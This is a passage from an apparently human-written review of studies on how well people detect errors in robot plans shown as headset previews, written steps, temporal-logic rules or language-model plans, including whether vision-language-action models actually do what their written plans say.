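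Wrong answers had no consequences for the participants. Someone whose own laptop was on the table might flag more plans, which would raise both hits and false alarms and leave d' about the same. They might also examine each plan for longer, which could raise d'.

Misalignment between the headset's picture and the robot, rather than poor judgement, may have caused some of the wrong answers. The experimenters aligned the two by hand and noticed the picture drift by several centimetres over long periods of use. A participant who correctly saw the virtual arm clear a block could still be wrong about the real arm.

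Finally, the participants only labelled movements, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether they could have fixed the errors. It does support the premise that people notice errors, with the exceptions above.

### Higher scores on other tasks

Other studies report higher scores. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a 2026 study by researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University, in which 58 people viewed scenes of a wheeled robot navigating. An Android phone app could mark the robot's destination with a virtual pin, draw its planned route, or show a virtual copy of the robot driving with a safety zone around it. Participants scored an average of 86.5% when asked to identify the robot's goal, say whether objects would get in its way, and predict which areas would stay safe for people.

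The questions followed the Situational Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which tests whether people can perceive their surroundings, understand them and predict what comes next. An average over such questions mixes detecting conflicts with simpler tasks such as recognising an obstacle, so it isn't a hit rate and can't be converted to d'.

It is also unclear how much the app contributed. NYU Tandon says people became significantly better at anticipating the robot, but it does not mention a group that answered the same questions without the app. People can often guess where a robot is heading from the layout of a room, so they might have scored well anyway. More than 96% of the participants said the app improved their understanding, but this is self-reported.

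A useful comparison would give another group the same information in a different form. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes such a comparison, between augmented reality and a mobile interface with equivalent information. However, its participants walk between stations and do their own tasks while the robot keeps exploring, so the design tests how well people keep track of a moving robot, which is in some ways harder than standing still to inspect a plan.

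The highest score comes from Gad's (2024) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, in which participants identified 97% of the planted failures. Through a headset, they watched a virtual robot arm act out a plan to stack a red cube on a blue one. Labels named each step, and participants could replay any step. Seven of the ten runs they judged contained a failure: the gripper stayed open or let go too early, the robot had the wrong position for a cube or its goal, or the plan lacked the step in which the robot grasps the blue cube.

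Only four people took part, so 97% corresponds to about one mistake. All four had both the labels and the replay, so the study can't show what either contributed, though participants said the replay helped. The test of false alarms was also weak, because the three good runs were identical and participants had seen a successful run before they started, so they could approve a good run by recognising it.

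The failures were also easier to see than most of Rosen and colleagues' collisions. The virtual arm couldn't move the real cubes, so Gad placed a virtual slab at the goal that took on the colour of whichever cube the robot had delivered. If the gripper never closed, the slab stayed white. Participants answered after the run, when the slab already showed much of the outcome, whereas a reviewer judging a 2 cm gap between an elbow and a lamp has no such indicator.

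### Planted errors in a handover

*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* describes an experiment in which sixteen people handed an 8 cm cube to a robot arm. They wore a headset in every condition. In half the conditions, it showed a wireframe cube where the robot had located the real one and a see-through gripper where the robot planned to grasp it. In some conditions, the software deliberately shifted the cube's detected position by about 10 cm in a random direction and rotated its detected orientation by about 10 degrees around each axis.

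Participants couldn't reject or edit the grasp. They were expected to move the cube to where the gripper was going. Each person repeated the handover until they had succeeded three times in each condition, which gives 48 successes per condition. The experimenters counted the failures.

| Failed handovers | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4 | 4 |
| Planted error | 10 | 4 |

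With planted errors, 17% of attempts failed without the display and 8% failed with it. Both this difference and people's movements fit the idea that they saw the error and compensated for it. With the display, they tended to move the cube quickly to the planned grasp and then hold still, while without it they kept adjusting their hand as the arm approached.

The numbers are small, though. If the attempts were independent, a gap this large would occur more than one time in ten even if the display made no difference. The conditions with planted errors always came after those without, so participants had already practised. An error of 10 cm is also hard to miss, because it puts the wireframe almost entirely outside an 8 cm cube. The experiment shows little about errors of 1 or 2 cm, which can be enough to make a gripper miss the handle of a mug.

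Small offsets may also cause false alarms. One participant found a slight mismatch between the wireframe and the cube distracting, although the experimenters had planted no error. The participant got used to it, but a reviewer who has learned to ignore a 1 cm offset caused by the headset may also ignore one caused by the robot.

These experiments suggest that people easily notice when the robot goes to the wrong place or leaves something undone, but judge much less reliably whether two things will touch. The coffee's route over the laptop doesn't quite fit either group, and none of the experiments included an error like it. The route is easy to see, but nothing collides and the mug reaches the right shelf, so a person will flag it only if they think of coffee spilling on the keyboard.

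### Noticing an error and recovering from one

People may also know that something is wrong but be unable to fix it. Darboven, Takamido and Ota studied this problem in *Enhancing Non-Expert User Interaction with Robots* (2024) with four people who had no programming or robotics experience. The participants worked with a simulated arm that had to move a box from one counter to another. In some scenarios, an obstacle that the planner didn't account for was in the way, or the goal was undefined.

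The interface showed the task as six boxes, such as "approach" and "grab", which turned green when a step succeeded and red when it failed. It also searched the robot's error log for keywords and suggested a remedy. Participants could drag the arm to a safe position, mark an area as off limits, or outline an obstacle by moving the gripper to three points. They completed 15 of 16 tasks, averaging about 3 to 7.5 minutes depending on the scenario. Their repairs moved the arm's joints 36% to 69% further than an expert's solution did.

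In the comparison condition, the same people had to fix the problem by writing code. They could search the web and use ChatGPT, but none completed a task, and all gave up after about 11 minutes. This is a very weak baseline for the interface, because few people would expect a novice to learn robot programming in that time.

Darboven and colleagues show that novices can use simple spatial tools to repair a plan once they know which step failed. But the software identified that step for them, so the 15 successes are not evidence that people would have found the errors in a preview. The software could do this only for problems it could detect, such as a collision or the planner finding no solution. A route that carries coffee over a laptop would produce no error message, and the box for that step would turn green.

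### What a displayed motion can and can't reveal

A spatial preview is best suited to errors of position. It can show that the arm will hit a lamp, that the gripper is heading for the wrong mug, or that the robot will put the mug on the wrong shelf. If it draws the full gripper and the object, it can also show a mug that tilts or fingers that never close.

A person helps prevent collisions mainly when the planner's model of the scene is wrong or incomplete. This is another reason to prefer a headset, because its wearer can see a real object, such as a lamp, that is missing from the model.

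Other errors, such as errors in force, leave the picture unchanged. Suppose a robot should set the mug down gently, but its plan puts the mug 2 mm below the surface of the shelf. If the arm and the shelf together give way by 1 mm for every 20 newtons, the robot will press down with 40 newtons, about the weight of 4 kg. No current headset overlay is accurate enough to make 2 mm visible. In a tablet system that NYU Tandon describes, the user places a virtual arrow on an object to show the robot where and in which direction to push, with a longer arrow for a stronger push. A preview could use the same kind of arrow to show the force that the robot plans to apply.

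Slipping is harder to show, because it depends on properties that the robot may not know. Two fingers can hold a mug if

2 × μ × F ≥ m × g

where F is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the friction coefficient between finger and mug, m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A full mug of 0.6 kg weighs about 5.9 newtons. If μ is 0.4, each finger must press with at least 7.4 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each must press with 14.7. A gripper that presses with 10 newtons will hold the dry mug and drop the wet one, and the ghost gripper looks the same in both cases.

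An animation can even hide the risk that an object will slip. In an early version of Gad's system, the software attached the virtual cube to one of the gripper's finger pads, so the cube followed the gripper and could never slip. A physics simulation can let the object fall, but its prediction is only as good as its estimate of the friction coefficient, μ.

An animation can show how fast a robot will move a mug of coffee, but the viewer still has to judge whether the coffee will spill. When a mug accelerates sideways at a steady rate a, the surface of the coffee tilts with a slope of a/g. In a mug 8 cm wide, the coffee rises about 1.2 cm at one side at 3 metres per second squared, but only 0.4 cm at 1 metre per second squared. If the coffee starts 1 cm below the rim, only the faster start spills it. Few people could tell the two starts apart by watching the animation, so it would be better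 for software to calculate the slope and warn them.

A movement can also be physically correct but serve the wrong purpose. If someone asks a robot to clear the desk, it may plan to carry a half-full mug of coffee to the sink. The preview shows an upright mug on a safe route, and only a person who knows that its owner is still drinking the coffee will object. Such errors are harder to spot if the preview shows one movement at a time, because the robot picks up a mug the same way whether it will then put the mug on the shelf or empty it into the sink.

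Written steps can make a motion's purpose easier to check. The run that Gad's participants found hardest looked successful because the arm moved smoothly and left two stacked cubes at the goal. The label described the robot as grasping the blue cube, but it had picked up the red one, and the cubes ended up in the wrong order. People could see the mistake only by replaying the movements and comparing them with the labels.

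## Plans written as steps, and the errors readers miss

For many robots, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) now writes the plan as steps, like the labels in Gad's study, before the robot computes any movement. A person can then review the steps before there is a trajectory to draw.

### How a language model writes a plan

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a typical setup. The planning software sends the language model the person's request, a description of the robot (for instance, that it has one arm) and a list of facts about the scene, such as which object is on top of which. The model returns a sequence of actions chosen from ten primitives, including "PickupObject", "PutObject" and "OpenObject". Each primitive has preconditions. For example, to pick something up, the robot must be near it and have a free hand.

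*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) outlines some alternatives. It explains that SayCan scores each candidate action on whether it serves the goal and whether the robot can do it. "Put the mug on the shelf" serves the goal from the start, but the robot can't do it until the gripper holds the mug, so SayCan chooses "pick up the mug" first. In its basic form, SayCan chooses one action at a time, so a reviewer has no complete plan to read. Two other systems, ProgPrompt and Code as Policies, have the language model write a program.

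*Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) notes that the language model can also translate the request into a formal description of the problem, which a conventional planner then solves. The resulting steps follow correctly from the description, but if the model misinterpreted the request, they will not do what the person asked.

Most language-model planners do not check that the instruction makes sense or that the objects in it exist. If there are two mugs on the desk, the plan may contain only the word "mug", and a reader who is thinking of the right mug will see nothing wrong.

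### The forms a written plan can take

A plan written in plain sentences is the easiest to read but also the vaguest. A list of primitives is more precise, because each line corresponds to an action the robot can perform. Participants in *SHRIMP* (2026) rated a system as more transparent when they could see such a list. Code can add numbers, loops and conditions, but only programmers can read it comfortably.

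A behaviour tree is a diagram that branches from a single root down to leaves, each of which is a robot action or a condition. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) traces the format to the computer games industry and explains how it works. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick travels from the root towards the leaves, and the branching points, called control nodes, determine where it goes. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" node tries its next branch only if the previous one has failed.

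A fallback node might have the condition "mug in gripper" as its first branch and the action "pick up the mug" as its second. If the mug slips out on the way to the shelf, the condition fails at the next tick and the robot picks the mug up again. The tree covers such accidents, which a numbered list usually leaves out, but its reviewer has to think through several possible runs instead of one.

Developers often praise behaviour trees for being readable. *CommandSwarm* (2026) points out that software can also reject a tree that contains a forbidden action. This check is useful, but it isn't evidence that people can find the errors in a tree.

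Logical rules differ most from a list of steps. They state conditions that the robot's behaviour must meet, and the robot may do anything that meets them. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) builds its rules from simple statements that are either true or false at any given moment, such as "the robot is at street 5". Temporal logic combines such statements with words like "always" and "eventually".

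Here is the mug task as sentences:

1. Pick up the mug.
2. Carry it past the left side of the laptop.
3. Put it on the shelf.

And here it is as a rule in signal temporal logic, which can also handle measurements and time limits:

F[0,30] (mug on shelf) ∧ G[0,30] (distance from mug to laptop > 0.2)

F ("finally") means that the statement must be true at some point in the interval, here the first 30 seconds. G ("globally") means that it must be true throughout. The sign ∧ means "and", and the distance is in metres.

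The sentences don't give a distance, so the mug may pass 1 cm from the laptop or 30 cm. They also leave unclear which side is the left. If the robot faces the person across the desk, its left is the person's right, and the laptop has its own left side. Real systems write such phrases too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot model that writes short steps for itself before it acts, and one example is "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". Mentioning the clothes helps, but a reader who can't see the scene still doesn't know which way the gripper will go.

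The rule gives a distance, but it still allows the robot to carry the mug over the keyboard at a height of 25 cm. It also allows the robot to put the mug on the shelf after ten seconds and take it off after twenty, because "finally" requires the mug to be there only once. This is a familiar problem in temporal logic, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation* includes a separate "stay" setting that makes the robot remain at its last location. The rule also doesn't specify how the robot gets to the shelf, and neither version requires the mug to stay upright.

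People also leave out steps when they write instructions for robots. In *ImageInThat* (2025), participants instructed a robot either by writing text or by manipulating images. They omitted an average of 2.0 steps with text and 1.3 with images, and they were less confident that the robot would understand the text unambiguously.

### Judging rules in a game of capture the flag

Many researchers recommend logical rules because, they say, people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran a test.

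They asked 62 people to judge rules for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue players had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a set of rules, and chose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
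- The rules are invalid, because a plan can follow them and still lose.

The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree (a chart of conditions, not a behaviour tree). They were at most about a paragraph long, according to MIT News (2023). Participants practised with feedback beforehand and earned more money for correct answers.

Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time without reading the rules would average about 50%, because half the cases in the pool were valid.

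Participants tended to prefer the English text, but they did not do significantly better with it or with the trees than with the formulas. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the main difficulty. People who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such rules, did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

Participants were also biased towards calling rules valid. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss, and both differences were significant. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In a safety review, this bias is worse than the opposite one because people miss the failures the review is meant to catch.

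Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, so their confidence was almost useless for spotting errors. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident either way. A company that rechecked only the plans its reviewers felt unsure about would probably find few of the reviewers' mistakes.

### Working through examples

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge rules better if they first have to draw examples. In this version, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, but they were longer than in the earlier study.

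A control group just read the rules and answered. The other two groups used what teachers call active learning. They had to draw three routes that followed the rules and won before they could answer "valid", or one route that followed the rules and lost before they could answer "invalid". For one of these groups, the software rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
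|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points, so drawing routes may still help. But the group with feedback took twice as long as the control group and got a third of its answers wrong. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

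The bias towards answering "valid" did not reappear. Participants were about as accurate on invalid rules as on valid ones, so the bias may depend on the task or on how many answers people can choose from. But Hurley and colleagues found that when the rules allowed a loss, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules. These people understood the rules well enough to draw three winning routes, but the rules could still allow a losing route that they had not drawn.

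One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether it could do so within the rules. If it couldn't, the participant checked whether it could run out of time instead. A person reviewing the mug plan could likewise ask how a robot might follow every step and still ruin the laptop.

### Is one plan easier to judge than a set of rules?

These experiments arguably made review unusually hard, because participants had to consider all of the many plans that a set of rules allows. Someone who reads a robot's plan for moving one mug has only that plan to judge. Siu and colleagues chose the harder task deliberately, because they expect operators to check a robot's rules more often than a long series of individual routes. That may be true of a robot that works from standing rules, but in a preview the person checks one specific plan.

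Some evidence supports the objection. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, but the earlier participants were researchers or students who had studied logic, and they chose between two answers instead of three. Sequences that broke the formula were still harder to judge, and in one round people did not get significantly more of them right than wrong.

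The objection is also weaker than it looks, because a short written plan can describe many different movements. "Carry it past the left side of the laptop" fits every route on that side, including one that clips the screen. A reader who imagines a sensible route and approves the plan is doing much the same as a participant who finds one winning plan and answers "valid".

Two recent experiments used robot plans that contained errors. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people accept or reject written plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Half of the plans written by a language model were wrong. Some contained an impossible step, such as leaving room 1 when the robot was in room 3, and others left a ball in the wrong room.

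Participants judged 76% of these plans correctly (an average of 1.52 out of 2). They also judged plans from a conventional planner, all of which were correct, and wrongly rejected 12% of them. If they rejected the language model's good plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its bad ones. That gives a d' of roughly 1.5, between the values for the monitor (0.94) and the headset (1.79) in Rosen and colleagues' collision experiment.

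This comparison is loose because the tasks were so different. The balls-and-rooms task suits text unusually well, since the route between rooms doesn't matter and a patient reader can find every error by tracking where the robot and the balls are. Even so, people seem to have missed about a third of the bad plans.

Accuracy rose to 88% when the plans came with explanations, but the explanations told participants whether the plan was right and what was wrong with it before they decided. The result therefore shows that people mostly believe a correct verdict, which a real system wouldn't always have. In another condition, participants could have the model rewrite the plan from a chosen line onwards. They then judged 69% of the plans correctly, which was not significantly different from 76%. Chen and colleagues suspect that people may check a plan less critically once they have had it revised.

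In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 93 people predicted whether robot plans would succeed. Some of the faulty plans could run to the end but produced the wrong result, such as a tower of blocks in the wrong order. Others failed partway through because a step's precondition wasn't met. In one, a one-armed robot picked up every block before putting any down. In another, the robot had to put a mug in a fridge but picked up the mug first, which left no hand free to open the door.

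Participants saw either a video of the scene or a video of a simulated robot carrying out the plan. The simulation improved their accuracy on plans with broken preconditions by up to 18%. Part of this gain presumably came from the error messages that the simulation could display when a step failed. The simulation did not significantly improve accuracy on plans that ran to the end, so it may not help much when the steps all run but the outcome is wrong.

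The fridge plan is an example of how a familiar word can mislead a reader. Gauthier and colleagues think participants read "PickUp" as something a person would do, even though they knew the robot had one arm. Picking up the mug first is sensible for most people, because they have two.

They suspect that language models share this habit because the models learn from human writing. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest planner in their tests, also produced plans that broke preconditions of this kind. If this suspicion is right, human reviewers may be worst at noticing some of the errors that language models are most likely to make. An interface could compensate by showing the robot's limits next to the plan, for example "one hand, now holding the mug".

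### Plausible plans from software assistants

The largest study of how people review step-by-step plans involved no robots. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant that could exchange currency, pay a credit card bill, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action.

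The plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip were good. The other three had flaws:

- **Currency exchange:** The plan put two transactions into one main step. Since each main step could produce only one action, the assistant bought the euros and never sold the dollars.
- **Credit card:** The plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, of which the user had given only the last five digits.
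- **Television repair:** The plan had an extra step at the end, for which the assistant had no matching action. In the example that He and colleagues print, it sent the repair request twice.

About half the participants could edit the plans before the assistant acted on them. The other half had to accept the plans as written, but still said whether they trusted them to give a correct outcome. Averaged over the three plans of each kind, about 13% of this second group distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the good ones, so their answers did not distinguish the two kinds (d' of about zero).

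That result looks worse for the participants than it should, because a plan counted as flawed if its text had a fault, even when the task still worked. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time with no user involvement, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome. The currency plan is a fairer test, because it always failed without an edit. Only 11% to 20% of the participants who couldn't edit that plan distrusted it. But to spot its flaw, they had to remember from a tutorial that one main step could produce only one action. Nothing in the wording looks wrong, and as He and colleagues note, the plans were clearly structured and seemed to cover most of what the user had asked for.

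Robots also follow conventions that a reader may not know about. For example, the step "put the mug and the spoon on the shelf" is fine for a person, but a one-armed robot may drop the spoon or never pick it up.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Edits raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged good plans. On the alarm task, those who could edit the plan got a correct result 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for those who couldn't. Averaged over all six tasks, plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale.

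He and colleagues also varied whether people could check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan. Being able to intervene helped most with the trip, where the plan was good but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip turned out right for 22% to 23% of people who could intervene, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. On the other tasks, the effect was small or inconsistent. The trip result suggests that some errors are easier to catch in a concrete action than in the plan behind it, though most people who could intervene still ended up with a wrong trip.

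Applying these numbers to robots would be risky. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current models write much better plans, so errors are rarer, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to see. A person can safely check a simulated bank transfer one action at a time, whereas a robot may have spilled the coffee before the person sees that its action was wrong. On the other hand, most people know from daily life what can go wrong with a mug, but few know which actions a banking program needs.

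Other software studies had similar results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people worked with an assistant that operates a computer. Together they got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online basket, but ten of twelve wrong on another task. Participants missed small errors that mattered.

Asking readers to identify a plan's unstated assumptions may help them catch errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The question about assumptions did the most to stop people from accepting faulty work, and it didn't increase their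 mental effort. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a review method by asking people which they prefer. In the mug example, asking about assumptions might reveal that the plan assumes the owner has finished the coffee.

### Which errors suit text, and which need a picture

*VerifyLLM* (2025), which describes an automatic plan checker, sorts the faults in language models' plans into missing, extra and misordered actions, and found all three in the plans of all five small models it tested. In principle, text is well suited to showing these faults because the reader can see the whole task at once. A ghost arm shows one movement at a time, so a viewer has to remember the earlier ones to notice a missing step.

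| Error | Written steps | Spatial preview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal, such as emptying the mug into the sink | Visible if the plan includes the final step | Visible only once the preview reaches that step |
| Missing or extra step | Visible, but the reader has to know which steps the robot needs | Easy to overlook if each movement looks normal |
| Steps in the wrong order | Visible to a reader who keeps the robot's limits in mind | Clear if the simulation stops at the impossible step |
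| Too much force or speed | Visible if the plan gives a number | Force is invisible, and speed is hard to judge |
| Wrong mug out of two | Hidden if the plan just has "mug" | Visible if the preview marks the mug |
| Route over the laptop | Usually hidden | Visible |
| Collision, tilt or bad grasp | Hidden | Often visible, but small gaps are unreliable |

The bottom three rows are the most certain, because a reader can't find an error in something the text leaves out. The case for text in the top three rows is weaker. Chen and colleagues' participants probably caught most of the faulty robot plans they read, but Gauthier and colleagues' participants did better on broken preconditions when they watched a simulation. The most direct comparison would show the same planted errors to some people as text and to others as a ghost arm over the real scene, but none of these studies did that.

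A designer can combine written steps with previews of the actions. He et al. suggest displaying each written step beside the action that the software would take. For a robot, a short animation could show that action. Beside "carry it past the left side of the laptop", the reviewer would then see which side the robot treats as the left and how close the coffee would pass to the screen.

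## Whether the robot does what the preview showed

A preview of the written steps and the movement helps only if the robot then makes that movement and gets the same result. A preview is faithful if the robot's actual path and the outcome both stay within a stated tolerance of what the preview showed.

For the path, the tolerance can be a distance. At every moment, each point on the arm and on the object it carries must satisfy

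distance from the point to its previewed path ≤ ε

where ε might be 2 cm. For the outcome, the tolerance is a list of facts that must be true at the end: the mug is on the shelf, it is upright, and the coffee is still in it.

This definition ignores timing. A designer who cares about timing can instead compare the robot's actual and previewed positions at the same moment, but that test is much stricter. A robot that runs 0.2 seconds late at half a metre a second is 10 cm from where the preview showed it, even if it never leaves the path.

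A preview can get the robot's path right and the outcome wrong, for example if the gripper follows the previewed route but closes on empty air. It can also get the outcome right and the path wrong, for example if the mug reaches the shelf but takes an unpreviewed route over the keyboard. In both cases the robot did something other than what the person approved. Better judgement wouldn't have helped, because even a reviewer who catches every visible error will approve a plan that spills the coffee if the preview shows the mug arriving safely.

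The tolerance ε also has to be smaller than the clearances shown in the preview. If the ghost arm clears the screen by 5 cm and ε is 3 cm, the real arm may clear it by only 2 cm, and an error in the headset's alignment could eliminate that remaining clearance.

### Where mismatches come from

**The scene changes after planning.** While the reviewer inspects the mug's route, a colleague slides the laptop 20 cm towards the shelf. The arm then follows the approved path exactly and carries the coffee over the keyboard. A reviewer wearing a headset might notice the problem, because the ghost arm now passes over the real laptop, but someone looking at a stored model on a screen could not.

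The preview usually repeats any error in the robot's model of the scene. If the cameras miss a glass, it will be missing from both the plan and the preview. If the model puts a mug 3 cm too far left, the preview will show the gripper closing around a virtual mug in that wrong position, and a person can detect the error only by comparing the preview with the real desk.

**An animated preview leaves out contact and friction.** In the animation, a drawer opens because the software moves it with the gripper. The real drawer may stick and the fingers slide off the handle, so that in the next step the robot pushes a mug against a closed drawer. A physics simulation such as SHRIMP's can show some of these failures.

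**The robot departs from the path.** Rosen and colleagues' planner almost never returns the same movement twice. If a system stores only the approved goal and plans again when the person says "move", the robot will perform a movement that nobody has seen. The same can happen during a task if a hand blocks the path and the planner finds a new route that avoids the hand but crosses the keyboard. The controller, the software that turns the trajectory into motor commands, causes smaller departures because it may lag behind the trajectory or round off its corners.

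Software that compares the arm's joint angles with the approved trajectory can detect a new route or a lagging controller, but not a moved laptop or a missed glass. In those last two cases, the arm is still where the preview showed it.

### Correcting the robot's picture of the scene first

*What You See Is (not) What You Get* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual reality system that addresses the problem of missed objects. One camera points at the table and another sits on the robot's arm. A neural network detects objects in the images and sends the headset each object's type, position and estimated size. The headset builds a virtual scene from ready-made 3D models. The person sees the table as the robot's software represents it, so an object that the network missed doesn't appear.

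The person first looks for such gaps, either by projecting the live camera image onto the virtual table or by comparing the camera views with the virtual objects. If something is hidden from the main camera, they can move the arm so that the arm's own camera sees it. If the network still fails to detect the object, they can pick a model from a menu and put it where the real object is. The motion planner then treats it as an obstacle.

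The virtual robot performs the task only after this, leaving a trail of waypoints. The person can move the waypoints and run the task again before sending the movement to the real arm. Correcting the scene first makes sense because the planner can use the corrected scene for every later movement. If a glass is missing from the scene and the person only drags a waypoint around it, that fixes one path, but the planner may send the next one through the glass.

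In *Happily Error After*, Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) tested the correction step with 56 people. A hammer, a screwdriver and a banana lay in front of a robot arm, and the software was set to leave one of them out of the virtual scene. Each person added the missing object in four trials with a VR headset and four with a screen, mouse and keyboard. People got faster with practice when using the headset but not when using the screen, and their accuracy in placing the object did not differ significantly between the two.

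In the practice trial, the virtual object ended up an average of 5 cm from the real one with the headset and 4 cm with the screen. These distances are rough because the experimenters measured from the centre of the box that the network drew round the real object. Still, a 4 cm error is enough to make a gripper miss a mug.

Many participants also moved objects that the robot had detected correctly, to "improve" their positions. Wozniak and colleagues point out that the virtual models didn't look exactly like the real objects, so it was hard to tell what counted as an error. A correction step can therefore introduce errors into a scene that was right. Participants also knew they had an error to correct, so the study can't show how often people would notice a missing object unprompted.

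### Robots that choose their movements as they go

All of this assumes the robot has computed a whole path. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, usually hasn't. It generates a short burst of movement from the current image, carries it out, then generates the next from a new image. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, ran their model in bursts of eight actions when they tested it in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. LIBERO takes 20 actions a second, so each burst lasted 0.4 seconds. When the person wants to review the mug's route to the shelf, the robot has computed only the first few centimetres.

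If an engineer runs the model in a digital twin and shows the person the result, the real run may still differ from the simulated one, even if the twin is perfect, because these models generate their movements partly at random. The robot could instead replay the stored movements from the simulation. It would then follow the path it had shown, but it would no longer react to what its cameras see, which is the main reason to use such a model.

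Designers have therefore used a written plan, a drawn path or a predicted video in place of the missing trajectory. Each type of preview can differ from what the robot actually does, and the types differ in how they go wrong.

### When the movement doesn't match the written plan

Some vision-language-action models generate a written plan before the robot moves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied how often the robot's movements achieve what the text describes. In one example, the next step in the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. They call this mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

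One model writes out all the steps of a task, the steps it has completed and the step it will do next. After training on ten LIBERO tasks, it wrote correct plans for those tasks 100% of the time, yet 8% of the runs failed. A person could have checked every plan, correctly approved it, and still seen those runs fail.

To close the gap, Wu and colleagues added a check before each step:

1. The model generates ten different movement sequences for the same written step.
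2. A simulator runs each sequence until the model is ready to write its next step.
3. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, compares images from before and after the movement with the written step and answers yes or no.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

The table gives success rates for the model with the largest training set, averaged over 50 runs of each task.

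| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

The check helped in every row of the table, but it can choose only among the movements the model generates. When the model had trained on ten tasks, the check made no useful difference to new combinations (18% without it and 16% with it).

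A bigger reservation is that the robot existed only in simulation. The software predicted the result of each movement by running it in a copy of the simulator used for the test, so its predictions were close to perfect. On a real robot, Wu and colleagues would replace that copy with a digital twin or a learned video model, and a missed glass or a sticking drawer could make the prediction wrong. GPT-4o also misjudged some cases where the gripper barely touched an object or something blocked the view. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

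Even if the text matches the outcome, it may not have caused the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes written reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. The distinction matters less for approving a plan, because the reviewer mainly needs the robot to do what the text describes. It is crucial for editing a plan, because if the text has no influence on the movement, correcting it won't change what the robot does.

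Two experiments on DeepThinkVLA differ on whether the model's actions follow its written reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the model a corrupted instruction, which lowered its success rate, and then replaced its written reasoning with the text it produces for the correct instruction. The replacement recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), by contrast, reversed the action named in the text, for instance from "grasp" to "release". The gripper's approach changed by only 0.1 mm, and 18.8% of the movement bursts differed from the original. Removing the text changed about as many (18.6%), and replacing it with gibberish changed more (22.2%).

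One possible explanation is that the text helps determine which goal the robot pursues but has less influence on when the gripper closes. The 47.8-point recovery came from tasks in which only the language specifies the goal. If this explanation is right, changing "mug" to "glass" in a plan might work, but changing "grip" to "let go" might not. A designer should test each type of edit before offering it to reviewers.

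### Drawing a path on the camera image

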